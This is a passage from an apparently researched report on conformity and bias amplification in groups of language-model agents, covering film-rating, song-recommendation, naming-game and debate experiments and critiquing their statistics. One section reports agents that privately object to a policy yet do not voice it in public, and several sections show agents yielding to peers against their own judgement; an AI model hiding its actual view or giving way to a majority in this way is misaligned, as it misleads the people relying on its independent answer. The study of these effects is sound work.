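Qwen3.5-4B gave way to the majority on 8% of questions when its own earlier answer was visible in the prompt, and on 89% when the researchers hid that answer. This fits the pattern explanation, since a model's own line may influence its next one just as its peers' lines do. The result also means that tests which let a model answer first and leave that answer in view may greatly understate how often it gives way when it sees the group's answers before giving its own.

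### When yielding is reasonable

Following a majority is often sensible. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of A on a question with two possible answers, and three others say B. Each of the three is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 for A. Each vote for B multiplies the odds of B by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so three votes multiply them by about 12.7. The odds become about 3.2 to 1 for B, which makes B about 76% likely, so the agent should switch.

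If two of the three copied the third, the three provide only one piece of evidence. B is then 37% likely and the agent should stay with A, but the display looks the same whether or not they copied.

Whether yielding helps also depends on whether the peers are right. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o four preselected peer answers. It was right 6% of the time when none of the four was correct, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. With the answers that the copies actually gave, the benefits and harms nearly cancelled out. Of 960 switches to a peer's answer, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 exchanged one wrong answer for another. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) also finds that following a better majority helps and following a worse one harms. It finds that models move toward their peers more than people do, which increases both the potential benefit and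 the potential harm.

Agreement among copies of one model adds little evidence that an answer is correct. A single GPT-4o agent answered 75% of Hao and colleagues' questions correctly. If five such agents made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The majority of the five copies was right only 76% of the time, because they mostly failed on the same questions. This rose to 77% both when the copies read one another's answers and reasoning and when each reconsidered alone, but reading one another's answers and reasoning used 57% more text. The copies ran at a sampling temperature of 0, which leaves them little room to differ, so a more varied group might gain more from discussion.

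The defence is weaker still for matters of opinion, because there may be no correct answer that other agents' answers could be evidence for. If 90 people out of 100 prefer bananas, someone who likes apples has no reason to stop liking them. Many opinions rest partly on facts, such as whether a tariff will raise prices, and people can learn something from the average rating of a film they have not seen. But when someone asks many agents a question to learn how views differ, they lose part of the answer each time an agent adopts the majority's view. If all the agents run on one model, the majority view may largely reflect that model's leaning, which each agent then treats as the independent judgement of many others.

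## An experiment in which agents see the average rating so far

In the film experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the average that agents see comes from other agents' ratings, whereas in most of the conformity experiments above, researchers wrote the peers' answers. Each new rating changes the average that the next agent sees, so an early lead can help sustain itself.

### The set-up

The researchers took titles, genres and plot summaries from IMDb, using only films released after 12 January 2025 so that the models could not have seen them in training. A hundred agents, all running on the same model, rated each film in random order. The models tested were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, Mistral-8B-Instruct and three versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All are small, and newer models have long outperformed them.

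Some agents had personas, which described a person's occupation, interests and background. Some agents, with or without personas, saw the running average on a line below the film's title, genres and summary, which made four conditions in all. The sampling temperature was 0.1, and each agent's final rating was the mean of three runs.

The experiment began with ten random "warm-up" ratings to steady the early average. If a program draws them evenly from 1 to 10, their average falls between about 4.6 and 6.4 two-thirds of the time, so chance decides whether the first agents see a mediocre average or a fairly good one.

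### How an early lead feeds back

Suppose ten agents would rate a film 5, 6, 7, 5, 6, 5, 4, 6, 5 and 6 on their own, so five approve of it and five do not. Each agent now sees the average rating so far and gives the whole number nearest to the midpoint between that average and its own rating. The agents do this twice, with warm-up ratings of 4, 7 and 8 the first time and 6, 2 and 5 the second.

| Agent | Rating alone | First run: average shown | First run: rating | Second run: average shown | Second run: rating |
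|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6.33 | 6 | 4.33 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.25 | 6 | 4.50 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.20 | 7 | 4.60 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 6.33 | 6 | 4.83 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 6.29 | 6 | 4.86 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 6.25 | 6 | 4.88 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 6.22 | 5 | 4.89 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 6.10 | 6 | 4.80 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 6.09 | 6 | 4.82 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 6.08 | 6 | 4.83 | 5 |

Nine agents approve in the first run and one in the second, although the agents and their order are the same. Agent 9 approves only because the average had already pulled up the ratings of agents before it. It would give a 5 alone, but it sees an average of 6.09 and gives a 6. If the eight earlier agents had ignored the average, it would have seen 5.73 and stayed at 5.

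How long the random start lasts depends on the weight w that agents give to the average, with 1 − w left for their own view. Ignoring rounding, the fraction of the initial gap between the displayed average and the agents' own average that remains after k ratings, the first ten of them random, is roughly

(10/k)^(1 − w)

After a hundred agents, 9% of the gap remains if they ignore the average, 30% if w is 0.5, and 79% if w is 0.9.

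### The measures

Zhong and colleagues first compute the cumulative majority share. After k ratings it is

M(k) = max(share of the first k ratings that are 6 or more, share that are 5 or less)

They then test whether this share grows, using the *Mann–Kendall statistic*, S. To compute S, they compare the share at every pair of moments, adding 1 if it is higher at the later moment, subtracting 1 if it is lower, and adding 0 if it is the same. In the first run above, counting the warm-up ratings, the share goes from 67% to 85%. It rises in 39 of the 55 pairs, falls in 14 and ties in 2, so S is 25. If the same agents had not seen the average, the share would have fallen from 67% to 54%, and S would have been −25.

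*Spearman's rank correlation* ranks the moments by time and by majority share, and compares the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of moments and d is the difference between a moment's two ranks. If the share rises at every step, every d is zero and ρ is 1.

Two more measures describe how tightly the last 30 ratings cluster. The *interquartile range* is the width of the middle half of the ratings. *Kurtosis* is the average of ((r − μ)/σ)⁴, minus 3, where r is a rating, μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. It is zero for a bell curve and positive when most ratings are close together and a few are far away.

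Neither measure is good at detecting a surviving minority. If 24 of the last 30 agents give a 7 and six give a 3, the interquartile range is 0 and the kurtosis is positive (0.25). Both count as signs of consensus in the experiment, even though a fifth of the agents think the film is poor. If 15 agents give a 5 and 15 give a 6, the interquartile range is only 1, although the group is evenly split between disapproval and approval.

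### Four conditions, four patterns

| | With personas | Without personas |
|---|---|---|
| **Average shown** | One side's lead grows and late ratings cluster | Whichever side leads at the start stays in front |
| **Average hidden** | Ratings stay mixed and neither side keeps a lead | Nearly every agent approves |

With both signals, S was mostly positive for GPT-4o-mini, and the trend was stronger for Mistral. In Zhong and colleagues' charts, however, S for GPT-4o-mini is far below zero for some films, which means the majority's share shrank.

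When they saw only the average rating, GPT-4o-mini's agents almost immediately settled on approval of a film called *Azzad* and disapproval of *Norma*, and the proportions hardly changed after that. This fits the formula for the random start. Agents without personas, at a temperature of 0.1, have almost no individual differences to counteract the average in the prompt, so w is probably close to 1.

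Personas alone kept opinions somewhat mixed. For GPT-4o-mini, the middle half of the late ratings spanned at most about two points on the ten-point scale for any film, and this spread was about the same when agents also saw the average. For this model, seeing the average most clearly affected whether one side kept gaining.

With neither signal, the agents were positive throughout. Other studies have also documented this default. In *GUIDE* (2025), a study of automated advice on research ideas, GPT-4o-mini gave papers an average of 6.40 with a variance of 0.10, while human reviewers averaged 5.13 with a variance of 1.46. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI-assisted peer review, found that five models underused the scores from 3 to 6, where most human ratings fall, and generally overused 7 and 8.

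Some newer models show little of this. GPT-5 came closest to the human distribution in *PRAIB*. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five models scored assessments of business risk an average of 0.46 points higher than 26 payment experts did, but GPT-5.1 was within 0.01 points of the experts. *PsychAgent* (2026) found no general inflation when a Gemini 3 model rated simulated counsellors.

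The positive default matters for the claim about bias because it is the closest thing in the experiment to an individual bias. But agents who saw only the average reversed this default for some films and disapproved of them almost unanimously, most likely because the warm-up ratings happened to be low. If social feedback simply magnified what was already in the model, these agents should have approved of every film.

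### Personas that match the film

Zhong and colleagues also compared each persona with the film's summary, scoring the words they shared and giving rare words more weight. Agents whose personas matched the film more closely gave ratings nearer to the running average. The researchers suggest that these agents were more confident in their own assessments.

That explanation is odd, since a confident judge should need the average less. A simpler possibility is that agents playing fans of the genre like the film, and so do most of the others. The measure is the distance between a rating and the average, which can be small even if seeing the average had no influence on the agent. Most personas also share few words with any given film, so there are probably few close matches, and a small set of ratings usually has a narrower range. Computing the same distances for agents who had not seen the average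 would help to separate these explanations.

### Is it a spiral of silence?

Every agent has to return a number, so the ratings cannot show whether an agent has withheld an opinion, as people do in Noelle-Neumann's theory.

Two later studies separate what agents think privately from what they say in public. *Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a town hall meeting on climate policy in which agents could decline to speak. Agents were less willing to speak when they reported more pressure to stay silent. But every agent had to fill in fields for the climate of opinion and the risk of isolation before deciding whether to speak, so the theory is built into the task. An agent that has just reported a high risk of isolation may stay silent only because silence is consistent with that report.

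In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, the researcher gave 16 of 20 agents a private objection to a policy and asked for their honest view before the discussion. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the objectors then did not oppose the policy in public. The range was still 52% to 92% after the researcher removed the instruction to fit in and the statement that others supported the policy. These figures count neutral remarks as not opposing, and the prompt still named whoever had endorsed the policy. Even so, not opposing a policy is closer to silence than a low film rating is. But the silent agents belonged to a majority, so the result does not show what happens to a rare opinion.

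A second objection is that a film's average rating is evidence about the film. The prompt lists it among the film's facts and does not attribute it to other agents. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models agreed with stock analysts more often when the prompt included the analysts' ratings. The film experiment cannot distinguish whether agents use the average as evidence, respond to social pressure, or tend to stay near any number in the prompt.

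Zhong and colleagues argue that the updating average distinguishes their process from ordinary anchoring, but they have no condition with a fixed average to compare it with. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compares a model's scores under three prompts: one with no extra information, one that labels the text a revision, and one that also includes an earlier score. Showing some agents in the film experiment a number that never changes would provide a similar comparison.

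### Is the trend real?

The majority share is cumulative, so each value is close to the one before it. After 50 ratings, one more can move the share by at most two percentage points. The usual significance test for S assumes independent values. With about 90 independent values, S would have a standard deviation of roughly 300 by chance, so a value of 1,000 would look highly significant. But when GPT-4o-mini's agents had personas but did not see the average, and so could not influence one another, S ranged from about −3,000 to 3,000. A large S for one film is therefore almost no evidence of influence.

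Another problem is that the majority share may include the warm-up ratings, as the formula implies. If it does, the share has to rise whenever a random mixture of ratings is followed by ratings from agents who agree. The warm-up ratings evidently did not count when agents had neither signal, because approval was 100% from the start. It is unclear from the paper whether they counted in the other conditions.

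Spearman's correlation has a worse problem. It was close to 1 with both signals, which Zhong and colleagues read as a steady increase, but it was also close to 1 in the two conditions without personas, where S was close to 0 and the majority share barely moved. They attribute the high correlation there to anchoring and to a fixed default, but a constant series has no upward trend that would produce a high correlation.

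The formula shows what probably happened. Suppose all n values of the share are equal. The usual practice is to give each of them the average rank, (n + 1)/2. The squared differences then add up to n(n² − 1)/12, and the formula gives

ρ = 1 − 6/12 = 0.5

whatever n is. The general definition of the correlation, which divides by the spread of the ranks, gives no answer at all, because the spread is zero. To get 1, a program has to rank equal values in the order in which it meets them, so that the first gets rank 1, the second rank 2, and so on. Every d is then zero. A correlation near 1 in a flat series is thus almost certainly an artefact of tied ranks, and a peak at 1 in the condition with both signals could partly be one too.

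The comparison between the two conditions with personas is still informative. S was centred on zero when agents could not see the average and tended to be positive when they could. S gives ties no weight, and cumulative values are a problem in both conditions, so the difference is reasonable evidence that seeing the average made leads grow. It is weaker evidence of how much they grew, because the paper reports the results mainly as charts of how many films fell into each range.

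### What later experiments add

The film experiment left out demographic traits, political questions and large models. Several later studies fill some of these gaps.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled experiment. It adapts Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs, with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. Each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1,440 agents did this without any information about other agents. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In eight of those groups, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

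Seeing the counts changed the pattern of recommendations in every model. It also made the outcome hard to predict, because groups running on the same model ended up with different hits. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. More capable models generally strayed less from independent judgement. In the human experiment, later choices moved back toward the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups. The models showed no consistent correction, and with sorted lists the average change was close to zero.

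This experiment confirms the feedback loop with a proper baseline, and with the eight non-reasoning models running at a temperature of 1 instead of 0.1. But like the disapproval of *Norma*, it mostly shows that early chance differences persist. The parallel groups diverged, whereas a bias shared by every copy of a model would have pushed them in the same direction. The personas included age, gender and country, but the researchers used them to create variety and did not examine whether songs preferred by one demographic group lost out.

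De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, come closer to testing political bias. They gave nine models 100 pairs of opposing positions and had agents choose repeatedly after seeing every other agent's current choice. When 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently moved to "gender self-identification". When 90% of them started on "biological sex classification", almost every group ended there. A large initial majority could therefore override the leaning the model showed from an even split.

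That is the strongest sign so far that feedback can magnify a political leaning, but De Marzo and colleagues estimate each model's bias from how agents respond to various majorities rather than from agents who see no one else's opinion. Their agents also had no demographic personas. Rossetti and colleagues (2026) varied the relative sizes of groups in debates between agents and how strongly similar agents were linked, and found that both affected whether opinions converged or polarised.

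The experiment needs a baseline in which agents answer independently, because opinions can converge even without peers. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, had ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds and answer a short questionnaire after each. On a scale from −1 to 1, the spread of opinion among agents running on Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.47 to 0.16. It fell to 0.14 when the agents answered the questionnaire repeatedly without discussion. For GPT-4.1, the spread grew to 0.60 without discussion and shrank to 0.34 with it, so a study without the baseline would have understated the effect of discussion.

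### An experiment that would test the bias claim

None of these studies compares a demographic bias in agents that see no one else's answers with the same bias in groups that see a running average. The film experiment could do so with modest changes. Researchers could write two versions of each plot summary that differ only in whether the central family is, say, German or Turkish. They would first collect many ratings of both versions from agents that see no average. The difference between the two versions' ratings is the individual bias. They would then have many groups rate each version, with some groups seeing the running average, some a fixed number and some no number. They would either leave out the warm-up ratings or balance them around the middle of the scale.

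Whether such an experiment finds amplification would depend on whether it measures average ratings or approval rates. If agents simply mix their own view with the average so far, feedback does not widen the gap between the two versions' average ratings, because the running average drifts toward what the agents would have said alone. But feedback does change how many agents rate each version above a given threshold. Suppose that ratings of one version average 5.7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that a rating above 5.5 counts as approval. About 55% of agents approve when alone. Once the running average has settled, mixing it into each rating with weight w leaves the mean at 5.7 but shrinks the spread, so 61% approve if w is 0.5 and 91% if w is 0.9. If the other version averages 5.3 with the same standard deviation, its approval falls from 45% to 9% when w is 0.9, so the gap in approval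 grows from 10 to 82 percentage points.

To test the other half of the claim, that minority opinions disappear, researchers would need different material, such as survey questions on which real groups are known to differ, with personas drawn from actual respondents. They would count how many of the last 30 agents still gave the rarest answer, with a separate count for personas from minority groups. They would also have to vary whose average the agents see. Soffer and colleagues cite evidence that models agree more often with peers whose personas match their own, so an average labelled as coming from a minority group might protect that group's usual view while speeding the loss of dissent within the group.

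## How repeated interaction turns a slight leaning into a group position

Each agent in the film experiment acts only once, by giving a rating. Agents that work together usually answer many times, and each answer becomes part of what the others see next, so a leaning has more chances to build up. The leaning can also change, because a model may respond differently once it has a history of agreements and disagreements. Researchers have studied this process in a word-matching game and in simulated debates.

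### The naming game

In the naming game, a program draws two agents at random from a group. Each picks a word from the same short list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ, and each then learns what the other picked. The program then repeats the process with another random pair. People who play this game in laboratories can settle on a shared word without anyone organising it.

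Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave the game to four language models, all now old. Agents earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt listed the agent's last five encounters, with both players' choices and the points. It described a game between two players, so agents could not know they belonged to a group. They earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

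Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters agreed on one. Three of the models took about 15 rounds of 24 encounters each, and Llama 2 took longer. Some letters won much more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, but this was ordinary amplification, since agents already strongly preferred A in their first choice.

The result was more surprising when the list had only two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, all four models chose the two letters about equally often in tests of 5,000 to 10,000 choices per model, but their groups still favoured one letter.

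### How neutral agents acquire a bias

Flint Ashery and colleagues tracked the bias in Llama 3.1 70B over an agent's first three encounters. The agent chose M 50.8% of the time in the first encounter and 48.7% in the second, neither significantly different from 50%, and 56.3% in the third.

At first, the agents followed a simple rule that treated Q and M alike. After a match they kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch they switched 97.3% of the time. They began to treat the letters differently when their memory held two encounters. Each row of the table pairs a history with its mirror image, in which Q and M trade places. A model that treated the letters alike would have equal numbers in each row.

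| First two encounters | Picks M next | Mirror image: picks Q next |
|---|---|---|
| Played M, then Q, and mismatched both times | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Matched on M, then played M and met Q | 15.9% | 6.4% |
| Mismatched with Q, then matched on M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The 56.3% is the average over the eight histories, which are about equally likely. Nearly four-fifths of the tilt comes from agents in the top row, which have failed twice and have no winning word to repeat. They go back to M far more readily than to Q. Other agents then meet M more often, match on it more often and repeat it, until the whole group uses it.

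The model is neutral when its memory is empty, but it shows a leaning after a particular kind of interaction history. A test of its first choice would therefore miss the leaning, even though it was in the model from the start, in the sense that the same prompt would always have produced it.

### Were the models repeating what they had read?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the groups organised themselves. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice is the best move. Many also predicted that players would converge. The models may therefore have been reproducing published research. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the program makes agents keep the word they last matched on, which makes further matches on it trivial.

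The original researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). When they asked models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, the models always answered one opponent. If agents always kept their first successful word, as the models recommended, the group would also find it harder to agree, because different pairs start with different words. The rule of keeping a matched word applies equally to every word, so it cannot favour M.

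The critics make a good case against treating the agreement as a discovery about spontaneous order, since the models were trained on literature that describes roughly what should happen. Their case on bias is weaker. The finding that players converge does not determine which letter they converge on, and Barrie and Törnberg hardly discuss why one letter should win. For anyone running a group of agents, it also matters little whether a lopsided outcome comes from recalled research or something else.

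### Four models and eleven pairs of words

Flint Ashery's later work with a larger team, the 2026 study by Flint and colleagues that supplied this report's definitions of individual and collective bias, replaced the letters with socially loaded words. The researchers took eleven pairs from CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark for stereotypes:

- her/his, he/she, man/woman and husband/wife
- Black/White, White/African and American/Mexican
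- straight/gay, old/young, short/tall and less/more

They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B, always with one model per group. Running a model at every encounter would have been too slow for large groups. But an agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters has only 1,365 possible memories. The researchers therefore recorded each model's probability of choosing each word given each memory, then simulated agents that chose words with those probabilities. As a check, Flint and colleagues compared 64 of the recorded probabilities for Phi-4 with the model's actual answers. Four differed significantly at the 5% level, and about three would be expected to by chance.

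All three outcomes defined at the start of the report appeared in groups of 24. Llama and GPT-4o groups both amplified a leaning toward "Mexican". Agents of both models were neutral between "White" and "African" when alone, but their groups favoured "African". In the reversal, an individual leaning toward "straight" became a group preference for "gay". The threshold for neutrality was strict, as an agent had to choose each word about 49% to 51% of the time.

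The models differed a great deal in how far interaction moved them:

| Model | First choices | Groups of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Close to neutral | Mild biases |
| QwQ-32B | Close to neutral | Anything from weak to strong biases |
| Phi-4 | Varied leanings | Roughly what a fixed leaning would produce in six of eleven pairs |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Varied leanings | Nearly always the same word for each pair |

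When choosing between "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical leanings when alone, but groups running on Phi-4 and QwQ-32B settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". The first choice therefore didn't predict the strength of a group's bias or, in this case, its direction.

### Larger groups are more predictable

Flint and colleagues then varied the number of agents. For GPT-4o with "White" and "African", they recorded the following chances of settling on "African":

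| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

This pattern arises because luck matters less in a larger group. In a group of three, whichever word happens to match first is soon in every agent's memory, and the group settles on it within a few rounds. In a group of a thousand, chance matches average out over thousands of encounters, and the small asymmetry in how agents respond to their memories decides the result. Adding up votes cannot explain the pattern, because if neutral agents simply voted, each word would win half the time regardless of group size.

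In every combination of model and words, the favoured word won more reliably as groups grew. Above a certain size, groups that could agree always chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to roughly 10,000, for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". A developer who tests groups of ten may therefore see each word win sometimes and conclude that the system is fairly even-handed, when groups of a thousand would always choose the same one. The only large groups that failed to agree were Llama's, which stayed mixed on "old" and "young" and on "less" and "more".

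The researchers also calculated whether a very large group would keep a word it had settled on if a few agents deviated. They assumed that every agent remembered only the settled word. For GPT-4o, the deviations die out in all eleven pairs, whichever word the group has settled on. New groups of a thousand always choose "African", but a group that had already agreed on "White" would probably keep it, at least until someone deliberately tried to change it.

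Llama behaves differently. According to the stability figures in the preprint, in six pairs the group can keep only one of the two words. The words that last are "gay", "she", "Black", "African", "Mexican" and "woman". A large Llama group would abandon "straight" or "man" even if every agent had started with it.

In all these groups, any agent may meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reused the recorded probabilities in networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, some with only four fixed partners each. Excluding Llama's two mixed pairs, the same word won most runs in every network for 40 of 42 combinations of model and words.

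Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. Freely mixing groups of 1,000 agents settled on "she" over "he" in 95% of runs, and larger groups always did. When each agent had four fixed partners, groups settled on "he" in 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and 100% with 100,000. Chance cannot explain a reversal that strengthens with group size. A group's bias usually depends on the model and the words, but occasionally it also depends on which agents interact.

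### Choosing a word is not judging people

The winning words in these examples include "Mexican", "African" and "gay". But an agent picks one of them only to match its partner, so the results are very weak evidence of how models treat groups of people.

CrowS-Pairs measures stereotypes with whole sentences, while the naming game uses only the words. Flint and colleagues suggest that leanings may come from word patterns in the training text, later training or the framing of the prompt, but they cannot separate these causes. They make no claim about which outcomes are desirable.

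The losing word's disappearance is not good evidence about minority opinions either, because the rules penalize dissent: agents lose 50 points each time they differ from a partner. A person who holds a rare opinion about tariffs usually has reasons for it and faces no fixed penalty for keeping it. The game is more informative about which word wins, since the rules do not determine that. It shows that a group can have a consistent bias that its members did not have at their first choice.

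Flint and colleagues found the same patterns in versions of the game with equal rewards and penalties, different memory lengths and different sampling temperatures. When they let agents add short justifications for their choices, bias still arose among neutral agents and grew with group size, but the researchers had not yet mapped the full range of outcomes in that version, including reversal.

### A formula for debates

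Agents in a debate see several peers at once, and the instructions usually do not pay them for agreeing. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes such debates with a formula that physicists developed for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. For two options, A and B, and leaving out random noise, it can be written as

m(t+1) = tanh[(λz·m(t) + b) / T]

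The group's position in round t is m(t), the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B. It is 1 if everyone chooses A, −1 if everyone chooses B, and 0.1 if 55% choose A and 45% choose B.

Each agent sees the choices of z peers. The conformity λ measures how strongly one peer's choice influences the agent. If λ is zero, the agent ignores its peers, and if λ is negative, it moves away from their choices. The group's total influence is λz·m(t), which is small when the peers are evenly divided.

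A positive individual bias b pushes toward A in every round, whatever the peers do. Dividing by the temperature T strengthens both the pull and the bias when T is low. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, then turns the result into a position between −1 and 1. It barely changes small inputs, so tanh(0.05) is about 0.05, but it flattens out as the inputs grow. This is the same rule that turns a model's word scores into probabilities, applied to two scores, +x and −x.

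Suppose b/T is 0.05. Agents on their own choose A 52.5% of the time, a leaning few tests would detect. The next table shows the share of a very large group that chooses A at three strengths of the pull.

| Round | λz/T = 0.5 | λz/T = 1 | λz/T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (alone) | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 53.7% | 55.0% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 54.4% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 54.8% | 62.1% | 92.9% |
| 7 | 54.9% | 66.1% | 98.0% |
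| End point | 55.0% | 75.1% | 98.1% |

The bias is equally slight in both columns, but with a pull of 0.5 the group ends near 55/45 and the minority opinion survives almost intact, while with a pull of 2 the group ends near 98/2.

The threshold is at λz/T ≈ 1. While the group's lead is small, each round multiplies it by λz/T and adds b/T. If the multiplier is 0.5 and b/T is 0.05, a lead that starts at zero grows by less each round (0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on) and levels off at 0.1. If the multiplier is 2, the lead more than doubles each round until tanh flattens it near unanimity. A small change in temperature or in the number of visible peers can therefore have a large effect near the threshold but almost none far from it.

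### What the formula predicts for small groups

Okawa adds a random term for small groups, which greatly affects what "bias" means. Above the threshold, a group can settle at either of two stable end points. In the example with a pull of 2, a group that starts with less than about 47.5% on A settles at the other end point, with roughly 2% on A.

Real debates often have three to ten agents. If eleven agents choose at random with the probabilities the formula gives, B has a majority in the first round in about 43% of debates. Some of these groups later move to A, and I calculate from the formula that about 61% of groups end up almost unanimous for A and 39% almost unanimous for B. Nearly every group loses its minority opinion, but the collective bias across groups is only 61/39. With a thousand agents, A's lead in the first round is usually close to its expected value, and more than 99% of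 groups end on A.

In both the formula and the naming game, larger groups turn a weak tendency into a certainty. In the formula, social feedback can crowd out minority opinions even if the model has no bias, because conformity above the threshold is enough to remove them, and bias only affects which opinions are more likely to disappear.

Okawa's main measure is the absolute value of m in the last round, so it does not distinguish between these. Okawa counts any lopsided result as biased because the tasks have no right answer. If half the groups ended unanimous for A and half for B, they would get the top score despite having no collective bias in the sense used here.

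### Tests on tasks, investments and judging

To test the threshold, Okawa had groups of agents choose between the symbols O and I, or decide whether Jane or John should get the first of two tasks. The second exercise used 33 scenarios from a collection on gender stereotypes, with tasks such as coordinating a security detail and arranging food and drink. Agents first answered alone, then saw the others' answers and were told to update their own. Okawa could also add a bias of any strength by raising one answer's score before the model picked.

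Even a weak added bias made groups nearly unanimous at low temperatures, but only a strong one did so at high temperatures. This held for GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 on both tasks. In the Jane and John scenarios, Llama groups reached almost complete agreement within a few rounds at low temperatures. The change with temperature was gradual, as the formula predicts for small groups.

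In the investment test, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each received an imaginary $10,000. Over seven rounds, they proposed portfolios, read one another's and revised their own. In the judging test, a group of six GPT-3.5 agents or six GPT-4 agents chose the better of two answers, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. Below a temperature of about 0.5, the investment agents quickly converged on portfolios concentrated in the United States, and the GPT-3.5 judges quickly converged on answers written by GPT-3.5. At low temperatures, investment returns were also worse, and agreement with human judges was lower.

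The chart of final bias against temperature supports the formula less than it seems to, partly because a low temperature sharpens an agent's own leaning even when it sees no other agents. The chart mixes this effect with that of the debate. Okawa also reports the movement from one round to the next, which is better evidence.

The agents were instructed to revise "based on others' opinions", so some of their conformity came from following instructions. The returns cover only five weeks, from December 2025 to January 2026, which is too short to show that concentrated portfolios were bad. In a version where agents remembered only the latest round, the bias persisted even at a temperature of 1.5, ending at 0.92 for investments and 0.89 for judging, where 1 is the maximum.

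Temperature also has less consistent effects in other settings, so sampling temperature is evidently not quite equivalent to the T in a formula for magnets. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) had 150 agents try to agree on one of thousands of English words, with the model deciding only whether to accept a proposed word. Raising the temperature slowed agreement for Llama 3.1 8B and sped it up for Phi-3 14B. At the lowest temperature, Phi-3 agents often failed to accept words they already had, accumulated more than 30 words each and did not agree within the time allowed.

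### How strongly each model conforms

Okawa also used the formula to estimate λ and b for each model in the Jane and John scenarios, based on how a group's position changed from one round to the next.

| Model family | Fitted conformity λ | Fitted gender bias b |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Strongest positive value | Toward the female name |
| Llama | Positive | Near zero |
| Qwen, base version | Positive | Near zero |
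| GPT variants | Negative | Varies by version |

The conformity estimates were similar for the choice between O and I, which suggests that gender content alone does not explain them. A leaning toward "Jane" fits a gender stereotype if she is being chosen for catering, but not if she is being chosen for security.

The negative values for GPT are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. With λz/T at −0.5 and b/T at 0.05, discussion would shrink the lead for A from 52.5% to 51.7%, softening the bias instead of amplifying it. Yet GPT-4.1 Nano is one of the main examples of groups that become biased. Perhaps the low temperature caused most of the bias in those cases by sharpening each agent's own leaning, or the formula may describe GPT agents badly. Either way, the negative sign should not be taken as a trait of every GPT model, since GPT-6 Sol readily followed made-up participants when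 the choice was between two suitable words.

*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) also tried to separate conformity from bias. It placed agents on a grid where each saw its four nearest neighbours answer yes or no. Conformity and bias both depended on the temperature, and both differed greatly between models, in kind as well as in size. A single number for a model's conformity is probably best read as a summary of one task at one temperature.

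### Does every extra peer add to the pull?

The formula multiplies λ by the number of visible peers, so doubling the peers doubles their predicted influence. Experiments on single models do not support this, since the shifts that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou measured barely grew as the number of participants rose above five.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had used the same tanh curve, without a bias term, in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024). They measured the majority's pull with a single number, which must exceed 1 for a group to agree. They found that groups above a certain size failed to agree, the opposite of what one would expect from the product λz.

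*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) traces this limit to perception. Agents that see a list of opinions follow a clear majority, such as 75 to 25, however long the list is. But they get worse at detecting a slight majority as the list grows, and at the start any majority is slight. If this explanation is right, very long lists protect minority opinions by accident. Showing agents an average or a percentage may not protect them, because the agents no longer have to count the opinions themselves.

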